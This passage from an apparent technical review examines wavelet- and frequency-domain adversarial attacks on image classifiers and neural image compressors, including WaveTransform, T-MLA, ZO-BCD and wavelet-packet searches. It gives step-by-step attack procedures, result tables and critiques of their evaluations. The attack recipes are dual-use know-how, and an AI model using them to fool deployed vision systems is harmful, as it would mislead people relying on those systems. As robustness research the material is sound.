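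For a biorthogonal wavelet, the matrix S that rebuilds the image is not Wᵀ, and the coefficient gradient is Sᵀ times the pixel gradient. Applying the forward transform W instead would give a slightly wrong direction. In practice, the programmer writes only the inverse transform and lets a library such as PyTorch differentiate it.

Kouni and colleagues give a general formula for attacks that use a transform D:

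gₖ = ∇L(θ, D⁻¹ mask(D(x + δₖ)), y)

The mask keeps or reweights some coefficients, and the gradient gₖ then goes into the usual PGD update. In this formula the mask acts on the whole image, so the attacker computes the gradient on a filtered image. WaveTransform instead keeps the unselected subbands in the image but does not update them, so it computes the gradient on the image that the classifier will receive.

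### WaveTransform step by step

1. Add random noise of up to 8/255, in either direction, to every pixel value.
2. Decompose the image into its LL, LH, HL and HH subbands.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for the coefficients in the chosen subbands, through the inverse transform.
4. Add 0.05 to each of these coefficients if its gradient is positive, and subtract 0.05 if it is negative.
5. Invert the transform to get an image again.
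6. Clip each pixel value to within 8/255 of the original and to the range 0 to 1.

The attack repeats steps 2 to 6 for 20 iterations and restarts from fresh noise up to 20 times, which allows 400 gradient computations per image. On an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, Anshumaan and colleagues measured these accuracies:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.38% |
| WaveTransform, LL only | 3.11% |
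| WaveTransform, all three detail subbands | 1.03% |
| WaveTransform, all four subbands | 0.16% |
| Pixel PGD | 0.06% |

With all four subbands available, the attacker can produce any image in the L∞ ball, so the last two rows compare two ways of searching the same perturbation set. The pixel search did slightly better, by ten images out of a test set of 10,000. That difference is too small to matter, but there is no sign here that wavelet coordinates help.

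The detail subbands look more useful to the attacker than LL, but they also hold three times as many coefficients (2,304 against 768 for a CIFAR-10 image), so a fair comparison would use equal numbers. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) made such a comparison on ImageNet with the DCT. It kept the same number of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, and the low ones always gave the strongest restricted attack. CIFAR-10 may behave differently, since *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* found that high-frequency attacks work best on normally trained CIFAR-10 models and low-frequency ones work best after adversarial training. On ImageNet, the order was the same for both kinds of model. The ranking in WaveTransform may therefore be genuine, but it probably reflects CIFAR-10 more than images in general.

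The perturbations were much less effective on networks other than the one whose gradients the attack used. On those networks, they succeeded on roughly half of the images (46.94% in the paper's text, 47.82% in a figure caption).

Anshumaan and colleagues also tried kernel smoothing, a defence that blends each weight in a convolutional filter with its neighbours so that the filter responds less to fine patterns. It did not help, as accuracy under the attack on all subbands went from 0.16% to 0.11%. Even a perfect defence against fine patterns would leave the LL subband exposed, and attacking LL alone had already cut accuracy to 3.11%.

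### Do the chosen subbands stay isolated?

To compare subbands, an experimenter needs an LL attack that changes only LL. However, steps 1 and 6 of WaveTransform work on pixels, and each can change the other subbands.

The random start spreads its noise evenly over all the coefficients, so on average three quarters of its squared L2 norm falls in the detail subbands. On a CIFAR-10 image, this noise has an L2 norm of about 1.0, while the largest perturbation in the 8/255 ball has a norm of 1.74. An attack on LL alone therefore begins with a substantial change to the detail subbands. Random noise does little harm by itself, but the attacker gets up to 20 draws per image and needs only one that works.

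Clipping then mixes the subbands further. With an orthonormal Haar transform, a step of 0.05 in an LL coefficient moves each of its four pixels by 0.025, or 6.4/255. Two steps in the same direction would exceed the limit even if the attack started from the unperturbed image. From a random start, about 40% of the pixel values exceed it after the first step. The table shows one block going through that step, in units of 1/255, with the pixels in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right.

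| Stage | Pixel changes | LL | LH | HL | HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 6, 2, −2, −6 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| After the LL step | 12.4, 8.4, 4.4, 0.4 | 12.8 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| After clipping to 8 | 8, 8, 4.4, 0.4 | 10.4 | 2 | 5.6 | −2 |

The step changes only LL, as intended, but clipping then lowers two of the four pixels. This changes every detail coefficient, including HH, which was zero. WaveTransform decomposes the clipped image at the next iteration, so these changes carry over.

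For LL, the detail changes disappear if the gradient keeps the same sign for two more steps, because all four pixels then reach 8/255. They remain where the sign reverses or the attack ends sooner. Without the random start, the pixels in a block would move together, so the 8/255 limit would never make them change by different amounts. Only clipping to the range 0 to 1 could do that, in blocks that contain very dark or very bright pixels.

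An attack on all three detail subbands has a worse problem, because it changes LL from the first step even without a random start. Adding or subtracting 0.05 in each of LH, HL and HH always moves one pixel of the block by 19.1/255 and the other three by 6.4/255 in the opposite direction. These changes sum to zero, so LL is unaffected until clipping reduces the largest one to 8/255. The sum is then no longer zero, and LL accounts for about a sixth of the squared length of the change. A second step with the same signs takes all four pixels to their limits, at which point LL has changed as much as each of the three detail coefficients.

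The accuracy of 1.03% was therefore measured under an attack that favours the details but also changes the coarse image. An attack that changes only the details might do nearly as well, since undefended classifiers are so easy to fool, but the experiment cannot show this.

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* describes an attack that mixes frequencies at a different point. The attack filters the gradient with the DCT, transforms it back to pixels and then takes the sign. The paper acknowledges that taking the sign moves some low-frequency content into high frequencies, so the L∞ perturbations are not strictly confined to the chosen band. The L2 perturbations stay within the band because dividing the filtered gradient by its length scales every coefficient by the same factor. The paper keeps the sign step for compatibility with AutoAttack.

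*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) attacks vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Each update takes a sign step in pixel space, projects the perturbation onto a low or high frequency band, and then clips it to 8/255. Low-frequency and high-frequency attacks both worked well on 400 samples, and the paper concludes that the vulnerability is not limited to one band. Clipping last can push some of the change outside the intended band, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion.

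Sharma and colleagues reduce the problem by applying the frequency mask to the perturbation both during the optimisation and after it. Masking last keeps the perturbation within the chosen band but can push pixels over the limit. If a clipped Haar block has changes of 8, −8, −8 and −8, removing its LL component leaves 12, −4, −4 and −4, and the first pixel is now 50% over the limit of 8. An attacker can satisfy both conditions by multiplying the whole perturbation by 8/12, because scaling moves nothing between subbands, but a single large pixel value then shrinks the change everywhere else. SSAH, a later wavelet attack, penalises changes to the coarse image instead of forbidding them.

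### WaveTransform against adversarially trained models

Anshumaan and colleagues also attacked two CIFAR-10 models adversarially trained against L∞ perturbations. Accuracy fell from 87.03% to 60.81% on a model from Mądry's group and from 84.92% to 62.73% on one trained with TRADES. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES, which adds a penalty to the training loss when the model's output differs between an image and its perturbed version.

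The drops of 26 and 22 percentage points are smaller than those that pixel attacks cause in the same models. The first model's clean accuracy matches that of a ResNet-50 in MadryLab's *robustness* library. RobustBench lists this ResNet-50 separately from the model in the group's 2017 paper, which has a clean accuracy of 87.14%. The library's documentation gives the PGD results for the ResNet-50, the TRADES paper gives those for its own model, and *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* gives the results for AutoAttack and its components.

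| Attack | MadryLab ResNet-50 | TRADES model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.03% | 84.92% |
| WaveTransform | 60.81% | 62.73% |
| Square Attack (black-box) | 58.12% | 59.43% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 53.49% | 56.61% |
| PGD, 100 steps (MadryLab) or 1,000 (TRADES) | 53.29% | 56.43% |
| Self-tuning PGD from AutoAttack, standard loss | 51.72% | 55.28% |
| AutoAttack | 49.25% | 53.08% |

WaveTransform is the weakest attack in the table. On the TRADES model, even the single-step fast gradient sign method did more damage, leaving 61.06% accuracy. Square Attack, AutoAttack's black-box random search, also fooled more images than WaveTransform, using 5,000 queries per image. WaveTransform left the ResNet-50's accuracy 11.6 points higher than AutoAttack did, and the TRADES model's 9.7 points higher. The budgets are nearly the same. The TRADES results use a limit of 0.031, about 7.9/255, so a limit of 8/255 would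 slightly favour WaveTransform.

These results are no evidence that wavelet attacks get past adversarial training. All the perturbations were inside the set that the models had been trained against, and the wavelet search was worse at finding the harmful ones. Someone who evaluated a new defence with WaveTransform alone would overestimate its robustness by about ten points.

The step size probably explains part of the weakness. MadryLab's 20-step PGD changes each pixel value by 1/255 per step, and the TRADES evaluation uses steps of about 0.8/255. A WaveTransform step changes pixels by 6.4/255 when only one subband changes. When all four change, half of the sign combinations move every pixel in the block by 12.8/255, and the other half move one pixel by 25.5/255 and leave the other three unchanged. Both movements are larger than the radius of the ball, so the attacker can jump from one side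 to the other but cannot make fine adjustments. A crude search works against an undefended classifier because adversarial examples are almost everywhere in the ball, but adversarial training makes them rarer. Rerunning the attack with smaller steps would show how much of the gap remains.

Restricting the subbands can also weaken an attack on a model of this kind. Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group with 10-step PGD at 8/255 and kept only the lowest DCT frequencies:

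| DCT frequencies kept per channel | White-box success | Transfer from another robust model | Transfer from an undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (all) | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| 24 × 24 | 48.1% | 33.1% | 14.4% |
| 16 × 16 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| 4 × 4 | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

The 16 × 16 row keeps as many numbers per channel as a level 1 LL subband, and this restriction lowers the white-box attack's success by about eight percentage points. The values in the last column are barely above the model's 12.9% error rate on clean images, so perturbations from an undefended model had almost no effect, whatever their frequency. On ImageNet, the same group found that low frequencies made attacks on defended models stronger. They suggest that CIFAR-10 images are too small to have the range of frequencies this requires.

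### Additive and nonlinear changes to the coefficients

WaveTransform adds a number to each coefficient. *T-MLA*, the attack on neural image compression, avoids this because of the equivalence between additive wavelet noise and additive pixel noise: noise N on the coefficients adds the same pixel pattern, W⁻¹N, to every image. It instead applies a nonlinear rule to each coefficient w separately:

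w′ = sign(w) × log(exp(|w|) + n)

When n = 0, the coefficient does not change. For small n, the change is approximately n × exp(−|w|) in the direction of w's sign, so the same n changes a large coefficient less than a small one. T-MLA thus aims to leave edges and other structure alone and put the change into faint texture and noise, where it is harder to see. A multiplicative rule such as w′ = w(1 + n) would change the largest coefficients most.

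The table applies T-MLA's rule to several coefficients, using the largest noise that the attack permits in each subband.

| Coefficient | Value of w | Largest n | Increase in w | Change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 detail, faint texture | 0.01 | 0.097 | 0.092 | 11.7/255 |
| Level 1 detail, strongest possible edge | 1 | 0.097 | 0.035 | 4.5/255 |
| Level 3 detail, faint texture | 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.9/255 |
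| Level 3 detail, strong edge | 2 | 0.030 | 0.004 | 0.1/255 |
| Level 3 coarse image, mid-grey | 4 | 0.017 | 0.0003 | 0.01/255 |

T-MLA nominally perturbs all ten subbands, but the exponential factor shrinks changes to the coarse image so much that they can be noticeable only where the picture is nearly black. At the finest level, where the limits are loosest, an edge of maximum contrast still receives more than a third of the change that faint texture does. A coefficient of exactly zero cannot change at all if the software follows the usual convention that sign(0) = 0.

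The equivalence also applies to the nonlinear rule, since an attacker who can choose any additive noise could produce the same images. The rule does change the perturbation set, because the permitted range for each coefficient depends on the image. An additive attack could reproduce this by giving each coefficient its own limit, small where |w| is large.

### How T-MLA searches, and how well it works

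A neural compressor uses one trained network to encode an image and another to rebuild it. T-MLA measures both the change to the input and the damage to the rebuilt image by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared error, in decibels (dB). A higher PSNR means a smaller difference, and each additional 20 dB divides the typical error by ten. A PSNR of 55 dB corresponds to a typical change of 0.45/255 per value, and 25 dB to about 14/255.

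The attack minimises a sum of three terms:

|PSNR(output) − 25| + |PSNR(input) − 55| + λ × (L1 norm of the noise)

The output term compares the compressor's reconstruction with the original image. The input term compares the attacked image with the original, and its target is 50 dB for one of the three compressors. At every iteration the attacker clips the noise in each subband to that subband's limit, applies the nonlinear rule, inverts the transform, clips the pixels to the range 0 to 1, runs the compressor and updates the noise with the Adam optimiser. The input target controls the average size of the pixel change, and the subband limits control the individual coefficients. The attack does not project onto a pixel Lp ball. A run takes about 20 minutes for a 768 by 512 image on an A100 graphics processor, or roughly 48,000 iterations at the stated speed.

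T-MLA compares this method with pixel PGD and with the same nonlinear rule applied directly to pixels. The results are averaged over three image collections and list the PSNR of the attacked image, then the PSNR of the reconstruction.

| Compressor | Pixel PGD | Nonlinear rule on pixels | T-MLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng2020-Anchor | 40.2 / 8.9 dB | 43.4 / 21.3 dB | 55.8 / 25.0 dB |
| Cheng2020-Attention | 30.7 / 6.4 dB | 37.0 / 32.1 dB | 49.1 / 25.2 dB |
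| LIC-TCM | 34.4 / 11.0 dB | 36.7 / 14.7 dB | 54.3 / 25.7 dB |

T-MLA changes the input much less than PGD, but it also does much less damage. On Cheng2020-Anchor, PGD's input change is about 6.1 times as large as T-MLA's, and its reconstruction error is about 6.4 times as large. On Cheng2020-Attention, the factors are 8.4 and 8.7. The two attacks therefore do roughly the same damage per unit of input change on both compressors, and T-MLA is clearly more efficient only on LIC-TCM. This rough measure slightly understates PGD's efficiency, since reconstruction errors cannot grow beyond the range of pixel values.

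T-MLA's advantage is larger when the attacks are compared at equal damage. On the Kodak photographs, with Cheng2020-Anchor, the self-tuning PGD from AutoAttack reached a reconstruction PSNR of 25.2 dB with an input PSNR of 42.1 dB. T-MLA did the same damage with a change about one fifth as large. But self-tuning PGD is normally stronger than plain PGD, and here it did far less damage while changing the image by a similar amount, which suggests that it is poorly suited to this task. T-MLA describes adapting it to the compression objective as future work.

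The main comparison also leaves out an attack that adds noise to the wavelet coefficients with the same loss, limits and optimiser, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the nonlinear rule, even though the argument about additive noise was the reason for introducing that rule. Applying the nonlinear rule to pixels does isolate the effect of the wavelet transform. The transform appears to help, since the pixel version fell short of the input target on all three compressors.

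Using one, two or three levels of the transform made little difference to the PSNR, which stayed between 54.3 and 55.1 dB for the input and between 24.4 and 26.7 dB for the output. With one level, the noise appeared in flat areas such as a wall, but with more levels it moved into textured areas such as the lettering on a cap. Five wavelet families gave nearly identical results, and the paper recommends Haar because it is the simplest.

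Smoother images lost more visual quality. On the Kodak photographs, the correlation between an image's local complexity and its relative loss of quality was −0.63 for Cheng2020-Anchor and −0.68 for LIC-TCM. The correlation was weaker, at −0.24, on the two larger and more varied collections, even after 10% of their images were removed as outliers.

Takahashi, Kimura and colleagues also use PSNR in *A Method for Adversarial Example Generation Using Wavelet Transformation*, but for an attack on image classifiers. They alter only the high-frequency wavelet coefficients, partly to avoid the block-shaped noise that an earlier attack produced by coarsely rounding the DCT coefficients of 8 by 8 blocks. Their best PSNR was about 43 dB, against 32 dB for the DCT attack, and their success rate was about 9% higher. The typical pixel change fell from about 6.4/255 to 1.8/255. Both attacks work in a transform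 domain, so the comparison doesn't show whether a pixel attack with the same PSNR would have succeeded as often.

T-MLA also outlines a defence that reverses the attack. Before compression, the defender searches for a small additional perturbation that makes the compressor's output match its input again. On one image, this raised the PSNR of the reconstruction from 24.2 to 39.2 dB and removed the visible artefacts. The defender does not need the original image, because the attacked one is almost identical to it. However, the defender has to run an optimisation for every image.

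## How can an attack succeed by changing few coefficients?

Restricting an attack to a few wavelet coefficients weakens it less than one might expect, because its effect on the loss depends on the square root of the share of the gradient's energy (its squared L2 length) in those coefficients. Two black-box attacks, from 2021 and 2024, change selected wavelet coefficients and fool undefended ImageNet classifiers more than 90% of the time. However, their perturbations are several times longer than the usual L2 budget, and a white-box attack on a few pixels can use a far smaller perturbation.

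### The gain from k coefficients

Suppose the attacker may change k coefficients, at positions forming a set S, and the perturbation has L2 norm r. With g for the pixel gradient and W for the orthonormal transform, as before, the first-order gain comes only from the positions in S:

gᵀδ = Σ (Wg)ᵢ (Wδ)ᵢ ≤ r × √( Σ (Wg)ᵢ² ), with both sums over i in S

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and equality holds when the changes are proportional to the gradient entries. The best S therefore contains the k largest entries of Wg in absolute value, and the best gain is r times the L2 norm of those entries. A white-box attacker can compute this perturbation by transforming the gradient, setting all but these k entries to zero and scaling the result to length r.

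An attacker who can change every coefficient gains r times the L2 norm of g. If the k largest entries hold a share E of the gradient's energy, an attacker who changes only those k coefficients keeps √E of that gain. For example, if E were 81%, the sparse attack would keep 90% of the gain, and a perturbation 11% longer would make up the difference.

The square root also helps when the gradient has no special structure. The table gives the share of the full gain for two artificial gradients. One has entries of equal size, and the other has independent Gaussian random entries, a few of which are large by chance.

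| Share of coefficients changed | Equal entries | Gaussian entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 11% |
| 1% | 10% | 29% |
| 5% | 22% | 53% |
| 20% | 45% | 81% |

So a sparse attack does not need a sparse gradient if the attacker can use a longer perturbation. The limit on perturbation size usually allows this when the classifier is undefended. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) took a single sign step of 0.05, or about 13/255, on 1,000 ImageNet images. They gave a random 20% of the values the correct sign and chose the other signs at random. The random signs mostly cancel, which leaves about a fifth of the full first-order gain, but the step still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images.

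### How concentrated are real gradients?

Ilyas and colleagues also measured the concentration directly, by computing how much of the L2 weight the k largest entries held in the gradients of a normally trained Inception-v3 on 5,000 ImageNet images. They found no significant sparsity in the pixel basis, a Daubechies wavelet basis or a basis fitted to the data by principal component analysis.

Cai, McKenzie and colleagues (2020) were more optimistic in *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)*. They sorted the entries of attack gradients at 100 random points by size and described the gradients as highly compressible, meaning that the sorted sizes fall roughly as a power law. But they worked with pixels, and only within random subspaces of 1,000 dimensions. The decline alone is also weak evidence of compressibility, because the sorted entries of any vector decline, including those of the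 Gaussian gradient above. The measurement by Ilyas and colleagues should count for more because it covers whole gradients, more images and a wavelet basis.

Ilyas and colleagues did find a milder kind of concentration. They averaged each gradient over square tiles, and the result still pointed in a similar direction to the original even when the tiles were large. For tiles 2, 4 or 8 pixels wide, averaging is the same as keeping only the coarse Haar coefficients at level 1, 2 or 3, so the cosine similarity they measured is exactly the √E of those coefficients. With tiles 6 pixels wide, their black-box L2 attack on Inception-v3 failed on 15.5% of images instead of 30.4%, and the average number of queries fell from 2,690 to 1,858.

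Training also affects how the gradient is spread across pixels. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, study why L∞ adversarial training produces gradients with few large pixel entries. They prove, for two-layer networks in the limit of many neurons, much data and a shrinking budget, that a training objective closely related to adversarial training selects an optimal classifier whose gradients have a small average L1 norm (the dual of L∞), balanced against the network's complexity. For a given L2 norm, the L1 norm is smallest when only one pixel value has a nonzero gradient. Their CIFAR-10 measurements also show sparser gradients after adversarial training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports more near-zero entries after adversarial training than after training that penalises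 large gradients, almost entirely in the green channel.

These results concern pixels, but they also limit how much a wavelet attack can gain. If the whole gradient lies on one pixel value, changing one level 1 Haar coefficient achieves half of the full gain, and changing the three level 1 detail coefficients achieves 87%.

### A black-box attack built on sparse gradients

A black-box attacker does not know which coefficients have large gradients and has to find them through queries. Cai, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *A Zeroth-Order Block Coordinate Descent Algorithm for Huge-Scale Black-Box Optimization*, introduced a method called ZO-BCD for this. Let u be the change to the wavelet coefficients. The attacker wants to minimise

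f( W⁻¹(Wx + u) ) + λ × (number of non-zero entries of u)

Here f is the Carlini–Wagner loss, which falls as the strongest wrong class catches up with the correct one, and λ sets the price of changing another coefficient. The attack works as follows:

1. Divide the coefficients at random into blocks of 170.
2. Pick one block at random.
3. Move all 170 coefficients by 0.01, some up and some down at random, and query the model. Repeat this with 52 different patterns of signs.
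4. Subtract the original loss from each result and divide by 0.01. This gives 52 approximate equations for the block's 170 unknown gradient entries.
5. Find a solution with at most ten non-zero entries, using an algorithm called CoSaMP.
6. Change those ten coefficients in the direction that lowers f, and return to step 2.

Ordinary linear algebra cannot determine 170 unknowns from 52 equations, but the unknowns can be recovered if only about ten of them are non-zero, because few candidates then fit all the equations. The number of queries needed grows with the number of non-zero entries times the logarithm of the block size, which here is 10 × ln(170), or about 51. The published algorithm has no separate step for the λ penalty, so sparsity comes from changing at most ten coefficients at a time.

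Cai, Lou and colleagues expected wavelet gradients to be even sparser than pixel gradients, but did not measure the wavelet gradients. Their convergence proof assumes exactly sparse gradients and a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. The attack can still work without these conditions because the gradient estimate only has to point in roughly the right direction.

They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception-v3 had classified correctly, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. They used a three-level transform with db45, a Daubechies wavelet whose filters are 90 values long. The table gives the average number of queries before the first success.

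| Attack | Success | L2 | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZORO, on pixels | 90% | 21.1 | 2,950 |
| ZO-BCD, all coefficients | 92% | 14.1 | 2,131 |
| ZO-BCD, all coefficients, periodic borders | 95% | 21.0 | 1,677 |
| ZO-BCD, only coefficients above 0.05 | 96% | 13.7 | 1,662 |

Restricting the attack to coefficients above 0.05 in absolute value excluded 67.3% of the coefficients on average and improved all three results. Nearly all the coarse coefficients exceed that threshold, so the restriction moves the search towards coarse patterns. This may explain the improvement, since SimBA, the black-box attack that tries one pattern at a time, also needed fewer queries when it used low frequencies.

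The comparison with ZORO is weaker than it looks. The ZORO row is identical to the result in ZORO's own paper, which used a different sample of 100 images. The advantage in L2 norm also disappears with a different treatment of the image borders. A filter near the edge needs values from outside the image. The main version supplies them by mirroring the image, which, with such long filters, produces 676,353 coefficients for 268,203 pixel values. Cai, Lou and colleagues call this slightly larger than the number of pixels, but it is about two and a half times as many, and the transform is no longer orthonormal. The periodic version takes the missing values from the opposite edge and adds no coefficients. It succeeded more often than ZORO with fewer queries, but its L2 norm was practically the same. It used the settings of the mirrored version, so tuning the step size might have reduced the norm.

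Cai, Lou and colleagues compared ZO-BCD with and without a wavelet transform on one-second speech recordings, but no experiment makes the equivalent comparison on images. Without the transform, the perturbation's peak was about 1.2 times as loud as the recording's. With it, the perturbation's peak was only about 0.2 times as loud, and the attack still succeeded on 99.9% of recordings, although the average number of queries rose from 894 to 3,452. This drop in peak loudness, an L∞ measure, is expected because each wavelet coefficient spreads its change over many samples.

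### How sparse and how small are these changes?

In their standard setting, Cai, Lou and colleagues assume that about 5% of the 676,353 gradient entries, or 34,000, are non-zero. The attack changes far fewer wavelet coefficients than that. They do not report the final count, but their settings limit it. Each step uses 52 queries and changes at most ten coefficients, so 2,131 queries can change at most about 410, or 0.06%. The large-coefficient version can change up to about 320 in its average of 1,662 queries. Even a run that used all 10,000 queries could change only about 1,920, or 0.3%.

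The perturbations are large in L2 norm. ZORO's norms are measured on pixels scaled from −0.5 to 0.5, which gives the same distances as a scale from 0 to 1, and they are reused in ZO-BCD's table without conversion. A norm of 13.7 is more than four times the common ImageNet budget of 3. Inception-v3 takes larger images than most classifiers, and Ilyas and colleagues call 4 a typical budget for it, but 13.7 is still 3.4 times that. A norm of 13.7 corresponds to a typical change of 6.7/255 per pixel value, compared with 2/255 for a norm of 4.

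The formula for k coefficients may explain why the perturbations are so long. In 41 steps the attack examines about 7,000 coefficients, or 1% of the total, and changes the most promising 6% of those. If the gradient had Gaussian entries, this choice would keep only about 6% of the full gain, even with perfect estimates. The perturbation would then need to be about 18 times as long as an unrestricted one to have the same first-order effect. Real gradients are larger along coarse patterns, so the true factor may be lower.

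Another test shows the same trade-off. When Cai, Lou and colleagues assumed that 1% of the gradient entries were non-zero instead of 5%, the L2 norm rose from 14.0 to 22.6 and the success rate fell from 91% to 86%. When they assumed 10%, the norm was 13.1. They describe the attack as robust to this choice, which is true between 2.5% and 10% but not at 1%.

### Searching wavelet-packet bands

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, choose the bands before the search starts. They use wavelet packets, which split both the coarse and detail bands in each round. Their formulas filter in one direction, so each split gives a low-pass half (a) and a high-pass half (d), and three rounds give eight bands.

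To decide which bands to attack, Zhang and colleagues made adversarial examples with PGD and the fast gradient sign method, using three datasets and four network architectures. They computed the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked images within each band. The similarity is 1 if the perturbation only rescales the band's content, and lower if it changes the content in other ways. It was lowest in daa and dad. They interpret these as the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands and call the result counterintuitive.

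They probably read the band names in the wrong order. In their reading, the last letter is the first split, which makes daa the high-pass half of aa. PyWavelets, the software library cited in the journal version, puts the first split first, so daa would instead come from d. A high-pass filter followed by the removal of every second value also reverses the order of the frequencies, which puts the highest frequencies in the low-pass half of d. With the names read this way, the bands have the following order:

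| Band | Frequency range, as a share of the maximum | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| aaa | 0 to 1/8 | 0.9996 |
| aad | 1/8 to 2/8 | 0.9713 |
| add | 2/8 to 3/8 | 0.9385 |
| ada | 3/8 to 4/8 | 0.8994 |
| dda | 4/8 to 5/8 | 0.8506 |
| ddd | 5/8 to 6/8 | 0.7702 |
| dad | 6/8 to 7/8 | 0.6915 |
| daa | 7/8 to 1 | 0.6473 |

The similarity now falls steadily as the frequency rises, and the bands from the second round fit this order too. The band da has a similarity of 0.6755, which is between those of daa and dad, its two halves in this reading. In the paper's reading, its halves are ada and dda, which both have much higher similarities.

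The similarity falls steadily towards higher frequencies because photographs contain little energy there. A perturbation spread over all the bands therefore causes the largest proportional change in the high-frequency bands, so their low similarity does not show that they contain most of the perturbation.

The attack searches aaa, daa and dad. At each step it picks one of these bands, with probabilities that depend on how well earlier steps worked, and chooses n random unused positions in that band. It then tries adding ε to all n coefficients at once and, if that fails, subtracting it, by the same rule as SimBA. If the transform is orthonormal, T successful steps give a perturbation with an L2 norm of √(nT) × ε.

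The success rate averaged 99% across eight combinations of dataset and model, with a low of 94.8% for a DenseNet on CIFAR-10. The average number of queries ranged from 59 to 235 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and was 381 and 426 for the two ImageNet models. Zhang and the same group published a journal version in 2026 with the same average success rate and interpretation of the bands.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, they also tested the bands separately:

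| Bands searched | Success | Average queries | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | 95.5% | 182 | 1.79 |
| daa | 63.7% | 263 | 2.20 |
| dad | 82.2% | 219 | 1.94 |
| daa and dad | 90.7% | 264 | 2.42 |
| All three | 99.5% | 235 | 2.35 |

Most of the attack's success comes from the lowest band, aaa. Adding daa and dad fools another 4% of the images but makes the average perturbation longer. Part of the improvement could come from having more positions to try, since aaa has only about 384 coefficients for a CIFAR-10 image and the attack uses each one once. Combining aaa with two different bands would show whether the choice of daa and dad matters.

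These perturbations also exceed the usual size limits. The L2 norm of 2.35 is nearly five times the CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the norm was 12.85 and the largest pixel change was 74/255. In the same comparison, SimBA succeeded on 98.4% of images with a norm of 4.65 and an average of 560 queries. The wavelet-packet attack therefore used about a quarter fewer queries than SimBA, but its perturbation had 2.8 times the norm.

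Zhang and colleagues do not report how many coefficients changed, so their results are less informative about sparsity than ZO-BCD's. Their visibility index implies that practically all pixel values changed, though rounding in the inverse transform may account for some of these changes.

### Sparse in pixels or sparse in wavelets

Changing a few hundred or a few thousand pixel values can produce a very different picture from changing as many wavelet coefficients. ZORO changed 0.73% of the pixels, or about 1,960 values on Inception-v3's input. The perturbation had an L2 norm of 21.1, so these values typically moved by almost half the full brightness range. Such isolated spikes are easy to filter out. Cai, McKenzie and colleagues replaced each value with the median of its neighbours and recovered the correct label for up to 92% of the successfully attacked images.

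Changing one wavelet coefficient, by contrast, changes a whole pattern of pixels. For the db45 wavelet, a level 1 pattern covers 90 by 90 pixels, although some parts are much stronger than others. A level 3 pattern is wider than the image. Changing a few hundred coefficients can therefore alter nearly every pixel.

However, a pixel attack can succeed without large spikes. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) capped the change to any single value in three white-box attacks with an L1 budget. In each of the 18 combinations of attack and normally trained model they tested, some cap of 32/255 or less kept at least 95% of the original success, with a median of 97%. The largest pixel change fell by a median of 80%. The effective number of changed values, defined as the squared L1 norm divided by the squared L2 norm, nearly tripled.

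The attacks have to stay within the cap during the search. On CIFAR-10, Shirian and colleagues compared this with clipping a finished perturbation to 16/255. One attack succeeded on 92% of images when it searched within the cap and on only 4% after clipping. Clipping removes part of the perturbation without letting the attack use the freed budget elsewhere.

The retention figures depend partly on how well the uncapped search worked. On an ImageNet vision transformer, one attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed some successful perturbations.

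On an ImageNet ResNet-50, an attack with an L1 budget of 20 and a cap of 4/255 still succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 89% without the cap. A perturbation within these two limits has an L2 norm of at most 0.56, which is also inside the usual L2 and L∞ budgets. ZO-BCD's norm of 13.7 is at least 24 times as large. An attack on an undefended model can therefore be both sparse and small, and the gap suggests that ZO-BCD's perturbations are large mainly because the attacker has so little information. The comparison does not show that pixels are better coordinates than wavelets, because the models differ and ZO-BCD has to estimate gradients from queries, while the other attacker sees them. A white-box attack on the k largest wavelet coefficients, at the same L2 norm as a pixel-sparse one, would compare the coordinates fairly.

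Adversarially trained models gave less consistent results. For two transformers trained against L∞ perturbations, one of the attacks kept 95% of its success only without a cap. This fits Lunk and colleagues' finding that L∞ training concentrates the gradient on few pixels, because an attacker with an L1 budget then gains most by changing those pixels a lot. But another attack on the same two models kept its success with caps of 64/255 and 4/255, so the explanation is at best partial.

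## Why can these changes be hard to see?

How easily a person notices a change depends on how fine the pattern is, which direction it runs and what surrounds it. The L2 norm does not measure any of these, so perturbations with the same L2 norm can differ greatly in visibility. A wavelet attack can place its changes in fine detail and busy texture, where people are least likely to notice them. Changing only a few coefficients does not by itself hide a perturbation, and it usually makes a perturbation with a given L2 norm easier to see.

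### Thresholds for wavelet patterns

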